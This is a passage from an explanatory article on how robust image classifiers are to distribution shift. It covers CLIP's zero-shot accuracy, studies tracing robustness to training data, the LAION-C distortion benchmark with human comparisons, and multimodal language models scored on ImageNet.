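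To classify ImageNet pictures, the user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a whippet" for each of the 1,000 classes. The text network converts the phrases into lists of numbers, and the model's first guess is the phrase most similar to the picture. Researchers call this "zero-shot" classification, because the model hasn't trained on any of ImageNet's labelled examples. One weakness of the method is that its accuracy can depend on how the user words the phrases.

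### Equal on ImageNet, far apart elsewhere

OpenAI compared a CLIP vision transformer with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101. Both classify 76.2% of the ImageNet validation images correctly. On ImageNetV2, ResNet-101 gets 64.3% and CLIP 70.1%. On renditions, ResNet-101 gets 37.7% and CLIP 88.9%.

ResNet-101's score on the new photographs falls exactly on the trend line, so CLIP beats the trend by 5.8 points, nearly three times the best result in the table above. CLIP's score is still below NASNet's 72.2% because NASNet started from a higher standard accuracy. NASNet remains the better choice for ordinary new photographs, and CLIP's advantage is mostly on pictures that look different from ordinary photographs.

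OpenAI's training images for CLIP are private. The research group LAION published large collections of captioned web images and used them to train open versions of CLIP. The scores below come from LAION's *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP*.

| Model | Validation set | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP H/14 | 78.0% | 70.8% | 69.7% | 59.2% | 89.3% | 66.6% |
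| OpenCLIP G/14 (larger) | 80.1% | 73.6% | 73.0% | 69.3% | 92.1% | 68.9% |

ResNet-152 has roughly the same standard accuracy as the smaller model, but in earlier tests it got only 29% on ObjectNet and 6.1% on ImageNet-A. (Scores on ImageNet-R can exceed standard accuracy because that set has only 200 classes.) In log-odds, the gap between the validation set and ImageNetV2 is 0.38 for the smaller model and 0.37 for the larger. The gap was about 0.6 for VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and NASNet. Three years of progress in architecture hadn't narrowed it, but web training cut it by more than a third.

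*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also shows zero-shot CLIP models far above the ImageNet trend in average accuracy on the same five shifted sets. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports higher effective robustness on natural shifts for every CLIP model it tested. These models also beat the matching standard models in plain accuracy on every natural shift except ImageNetV2. On other kinds of shift, CLIP generally brought no improvement in that benchmark.

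More training computation lowers error on both ImageNet and unusual images. Cherti (2023), in *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language Image Learning*, fitted curves of the form E = a·C^(−b), relating error rate E to training computation C, for OpenAI's models and for open ones. By these curves, ten times the computation lowers ImageNet error by 22% in one family and 31% in the other. The average error on the five shifted sets falls more, by 26% and 42% in the same order.

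### What further training on ImageNet does

OpenAI suspected that ordinary networks do well on ImageNet partly by "cheating", like a student who has practised only on past exam papers. Recht and colleagues had looked for overfitting to the test set. OpenAI's suspicion was broader because it concerned everything that training and validation images have in common.

OpenAI fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's image features using ImageNet's labels. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost 10 points but did not improve average accuracy on seven robustness test sets. By the trend line for ordinary networks, a rise from 76% to 86% on the ImageNet validation set would come with a gain of about 12 points on ImageNetV2, so the usual relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on other test sets did not hold.

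Some of those 10 points probably came from learning ImageNet's conventions, such as which of several valid labels a picture of a desk usually has. Learning these would help little on other test sets. But a classifier fitted to ImageNet may also come to rely on clues that work only on ImageNet.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Andreassen and colleagues, which found that models' effective robustness fell almost steadily during fine-tuning. Effective robustness can fall because standard accuracy rises while accuracy on unusual images stays the same, so a fall doesn't necessarily mean more errors on unusual images. Accuracy on these images can also remain high after fine-tuning, as with the CLIP model fine-tuned using the CAR-FT method, which still classifies most of ImageNet-A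 correctly.

### Captions, loss or pictures

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet network in several ways, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training pictures, the kind of pictures, the training captions, the test phrases, and the contrastive loss. The experiments with smaller training sets had largely ruled out the number of pictures. CLIP's designers had already found that its architecture and size didn't matter either.

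To isolate the effect of the captions, the team needed one set of pictures with both captions and class labels. Many of ImageNet's photographs came from Flickr, where the original text was often still available. The team started with the web addresses in the full ImageNet and kept the 642,147 Flickr photographs from the competition's classes. After removing pictures that weren't in the competition's training set, and text with profanity, they had 463,622 photographs with titles, descriptions and tags. One photograph of a payphone, for example, has the title "A Phone Call at Night". The text contains the class name for 94% of the pictures.

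They then trained a CLIP model on the captions, and its image network on the class labels as usual. If captions made networks robust, the CLIP model should have scored above the trend. It got 31.5% on the validation set and 24.0% on ImageNetV2, close to the 23.9% predicted by extending the trend line of Taori and colleagues down to such low accuracies. Five more versions, trained with shorter text or only English text, were also within a percentage point of the line. The main version got only 2.7% on sketches, so a network evidently doesn't learn much about drawings from captions of ImageNet photographs.

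The second experiment kept the web pictures but removed the language, using YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned pictures. The team first trained a network on the pictures alone with SimCLR, a method that trains a network to produce similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture. They then searched the captions for class names, so that a picture captioned "Muchelney church" got the label "church", and discarded the captions. The resulting ordinary classifier, trained without a language model, performed about as well as one trained in the CLIP manner on the same pictures.

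Fang, Ilharco and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training pictures. Captions help indirectly, because developers can use a far more varied collection of pictures when nobody has to label them by hand.

The case against captions as the main cause is strong, but "almost exclusively" may be too strong a claim. The first experiment used under half a million pictures, while CLIP had more than 800 times as many, and an effect of language might appear only at that scale. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, also found that the training method can affect robustness even when the pictures stay the same. In their controlled comparison, convolutional networks trained on class names found in captions could be more robust than CLIP-style models trained on the same data. This agrees with the finding by Fang, Ilharco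 and colleagues that a network doesn't need to learn from full captions.

### Whether the old tests are still unusual

The training images could be responsible in either of two ways. Their variety might teach a network to recognise a whippet by features that are reliable in any style of picture. Or they might include sketches of whippets, in which case a test on sketches would no longer measure how well the network handles an unfamiliar style.

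In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) favour the second explanation for many of the old tests. They searched LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web pictures, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression. For differences in style, such as drawings, they cite two studies by Mayilvahanan and colleagues as evidence that the usual test sets overlap with LAION-400M.

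OpenAI's own results support this. CLIP reads printed text in pictures well, but it correctly classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, an easy test set on which people score 99.75%. OpenAI attributes this to CLIP generalising poorly to images that its training set didn't cover. LAION's smaller model scored 72.9% on MNIST and its larger one 71.6%, even though the larger one had beaten the smaller on all five shifted ImageNet sets.

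Overlap shows that similar pictures were available, but not how much they contributed to the score. To test this directly, researchers can remove the sketches from the training set, train again, and compare the result with a network trained on an equally large random selection from the original set. Without the second network, a drop in accuracy could come from having fewer pictures.

Effective robustness is also harder to interpret when networks were trained on different data. The measure treats ImageNet accuracy as accuracy on familiar pictures, which holds for VGG-16 but not for CLIP.

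| | ImageNet-style half | Web-style half | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on ImageNet | 76% | 50% | 63% |
| Network trained on web pictures | 76% | 80% | 78% |

The two networks tie on ImageNet, so the second appears to have 15 points of effective robustness. But it trained on web-style pictures, so it may be no better than the first at handling pictures unlike its training data. A fairer comparison would hold accuracy constant on both ImageNet and web-style pictures.

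The source of a network's robustness matters for predicting how it will handle pictures that are rare even on the web, such as scans from a new type of medical device. A network that gained its robustness from similar training examples would have no advantage there. CLIP's correct answers are still just as useful for sorting sketches.

### LAION-C: distortions that are rare on the web

Li and colleagues therefore built a test set with six distortions, each at five strengths. The distortions are so artificial that even a collection of images from the web should contain few of them.

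- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with another small picture of similar average colour.
- **Glitched** shifts strips of the picture sideways and displaces its colour channels.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, bent strokes.
- **Luminance checkerboard** makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker.
- **Geometric shapes** covers the picture with up to 1,000 circles, stars and squares.
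- **Stickers** covers it with up to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.

The pictures come from the ImageNet validation set. Because people can't choose quickly between 1,000 names, the team grouped 285 classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and tool, with 273 pictures each. Random guessing among the 16 would score about 6%. There are 131,040 images across all the distortions and strengths.

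To check that the new images are less familiar, the team used the Fréchet inception distance to compare both sets of distorted images with LAION's. This distance measures how much two collections differ in the average and spread of a network's internal values. It was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

They tested 58 vision models, two multimodal language models and 19 people. Each person saw 600 pictures. Each picture appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the person then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each person saw at most two of the six distortions, so about six people saw each one. The "best people" row below combines the highest human score on each distortion. The first group of distortions is mosaic, glitched and vertical lines, and the second is the other three.

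| | Standard accuracy | First group | Second group | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA, giant | 89.8% | 57.7% | 77.2% | 67.5% |
| EVA-02, large | 90.1% | 63.3% | 70.2% | 66.8% |
| CLIP ViT-H, further trained on ImageNet | 88.6% | 55.4% | 59.1% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o | – | 51.1% | 56.9% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 39.4% | 61.1% | 50.2% |
| ResNet-50, newer recipe | 81.2% | 22.5% | 17.2% | 19.9% |
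| Best people | – | 64.0% | 46.5% | 55.2% |
| Average person | – | 55.1% | 38.8% | 47.0% |

Li and colleagues call this a paradigm shift, from people outperforming models to the best models matching or beating the best people. The overall scores support that, but nearly all of the models' lead comes from the second group. On mosaics, glitches and lines, EVA-02 does about as well as the best people.

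In the second group, the shapes and stickers cover about 60 to 90% of the object. The team suspects that a network can sometimes name a boat from the strips of water still visible around it. The EVA networks also had relevant training, since they learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures. People might have done better with more than 2.5 seconds.

The mistakes support the idea that networks and people use different clues. To compare them, the team used **error consistency**,

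κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of pictures that two observers both get right or both get wrong, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If each is right 60% of the time, chance alone gives 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. An actual share of 70% would make κ 0.375. Between people and the vision models, κ ranged from about 0 to 0.4, no higher than in earlier work with older networks. The models had become more accurate without becoming more like people.

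Results on LAION-C also suggest that training on two billion web pictures doesn't guarantee an advantage on distortions that the web lacks. Two vision transformers of the same size class have almost equal standard accuracy, 85.4% and 85.5%. The one trained first on two billion LAION pictures gets 36.4% on LAION-C, while the one trained only on ImageNet-21K, the larger ImageNet collection, gets 47.1%. The comparison isn't clean, because the web-trained network cuts pictures into coarser patches, which may be why it does worse.

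When the team trained the CLIP ViT-H model further on 336,000 pictures with the same distortions, its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, so the low scores don't mean that the distortions destroyed the objects. The older benchmark is still useful. Among 40 models that score at least 60% on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C and LAION-C rank about five out of six pairs in the same order. But LAION-C is entirely synthetic, and like ImageNet-C it can't show how a model will do on a new kind of photograph.

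### Multimodal models as classifiers

Multimodal language models such as GPT-4o and Gemini are awkward to score on ImageNet because they answer in words, and the answer may not be one of the 1,000 class names. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to score them.

In a multiple-choice test, the model picks from four names, which makes the task far too easy. Using wrong options that networks often confuse with the right name lowered accuracy by 10 to 15% compared with using random ones. In a closed test, the prompt lists all 1,000 names. Models sometimes answer with a name that isn't on the list, which earlier studies counted as a mistake. Kisel and colleagues instead used a text network to match such answers to the closest class name. In an open test, the model names the object freely, and the same kind of matching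 assigns its answer to a class.

Some models' scores depend heavily on the test method. LLaVA-OneVision scored 43.4% in the strict closed test, 52.7% with matching and 62.0% in the open test. GPT-4o scored 75.4%, 76.4% and 70.9% respectively, so no single method gives every model its highest score.

The study covers 31,250 validation images from 625 classes. The team relabelled each image with all its valid labels. For each multimodal model, the table gives the better of its results on the open test and the closed test with matching. The last column covers the 1,894 images that, according to the annotators, have only one valid label, which differs from the original.

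| Model | Source of its class knowledge | Original labels | New labels | Images with a corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | ImageNet labels | 90.1% | 90.0% | 26.8% |
| DINOv3, 7B | 11 most similar ImageNet training images | 84.2% | 85.6% | 27.1% |
| SigLIP 2, giant | Captions, as in CLIP | 84.1% | 87.1% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | General training | 76.4% | 82.4% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | General training | 68.7% | 76.7% | 37.9% |

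DINOv3 is a vision network that learns from pictures without labels. Its largest version here classifies a picture by finding the most similar training images and using their labels. A smaller version that uses text descriptions instead scores 36.0% on the images with a corrected label, although it is less accurate overall. This suggests that the low score in the table is due more to ImageNet's labels than to the network.

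With the new labels, the gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 shrinks from 13.7 points to 7.7. The scoring raises every model's result by counting any answer as correct for the 4.3% of images that show nothing from the 1,000 classes. Without those images the gap is 8.0 points, so this rule does not explain the improvement. When annotators re-examined a set of disputed images, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own for about half of them.

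GPT-4o also shows how far a web-trained system can depart from the old trend. It scores 76.4% on the original labels, close to ResNet-50's usual 76.1%. The 625 classes seem about as hard as the full set, since EVA-02 scores 90.1% on both. On LAION-C, GPT-4o scores 54.1%, while a ResNet-50 with a newer training recipe and higher standard accuracy scores 19.9%. LAION-C's 16 broad classes probably help GPT-4o, because it doesn't have to name the exact breed of dog or type of bridge, but this advantage would have to be very large to explain the 34-point difference.

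These scores apply only to particular model versions and settings. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and Kisel and colleagues left out GPT-5 only because of technical problems with access, so newer models may well do better. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) tested three multimodal models on 6,874 images, giving them the full list of class names and one attempt per image. Llama 4 Scout always gave its most probable answer, but Gemini 2.0 Flash ran with its default settings, under which it picks words partly at random, so a second run could have given it a slightly different score.
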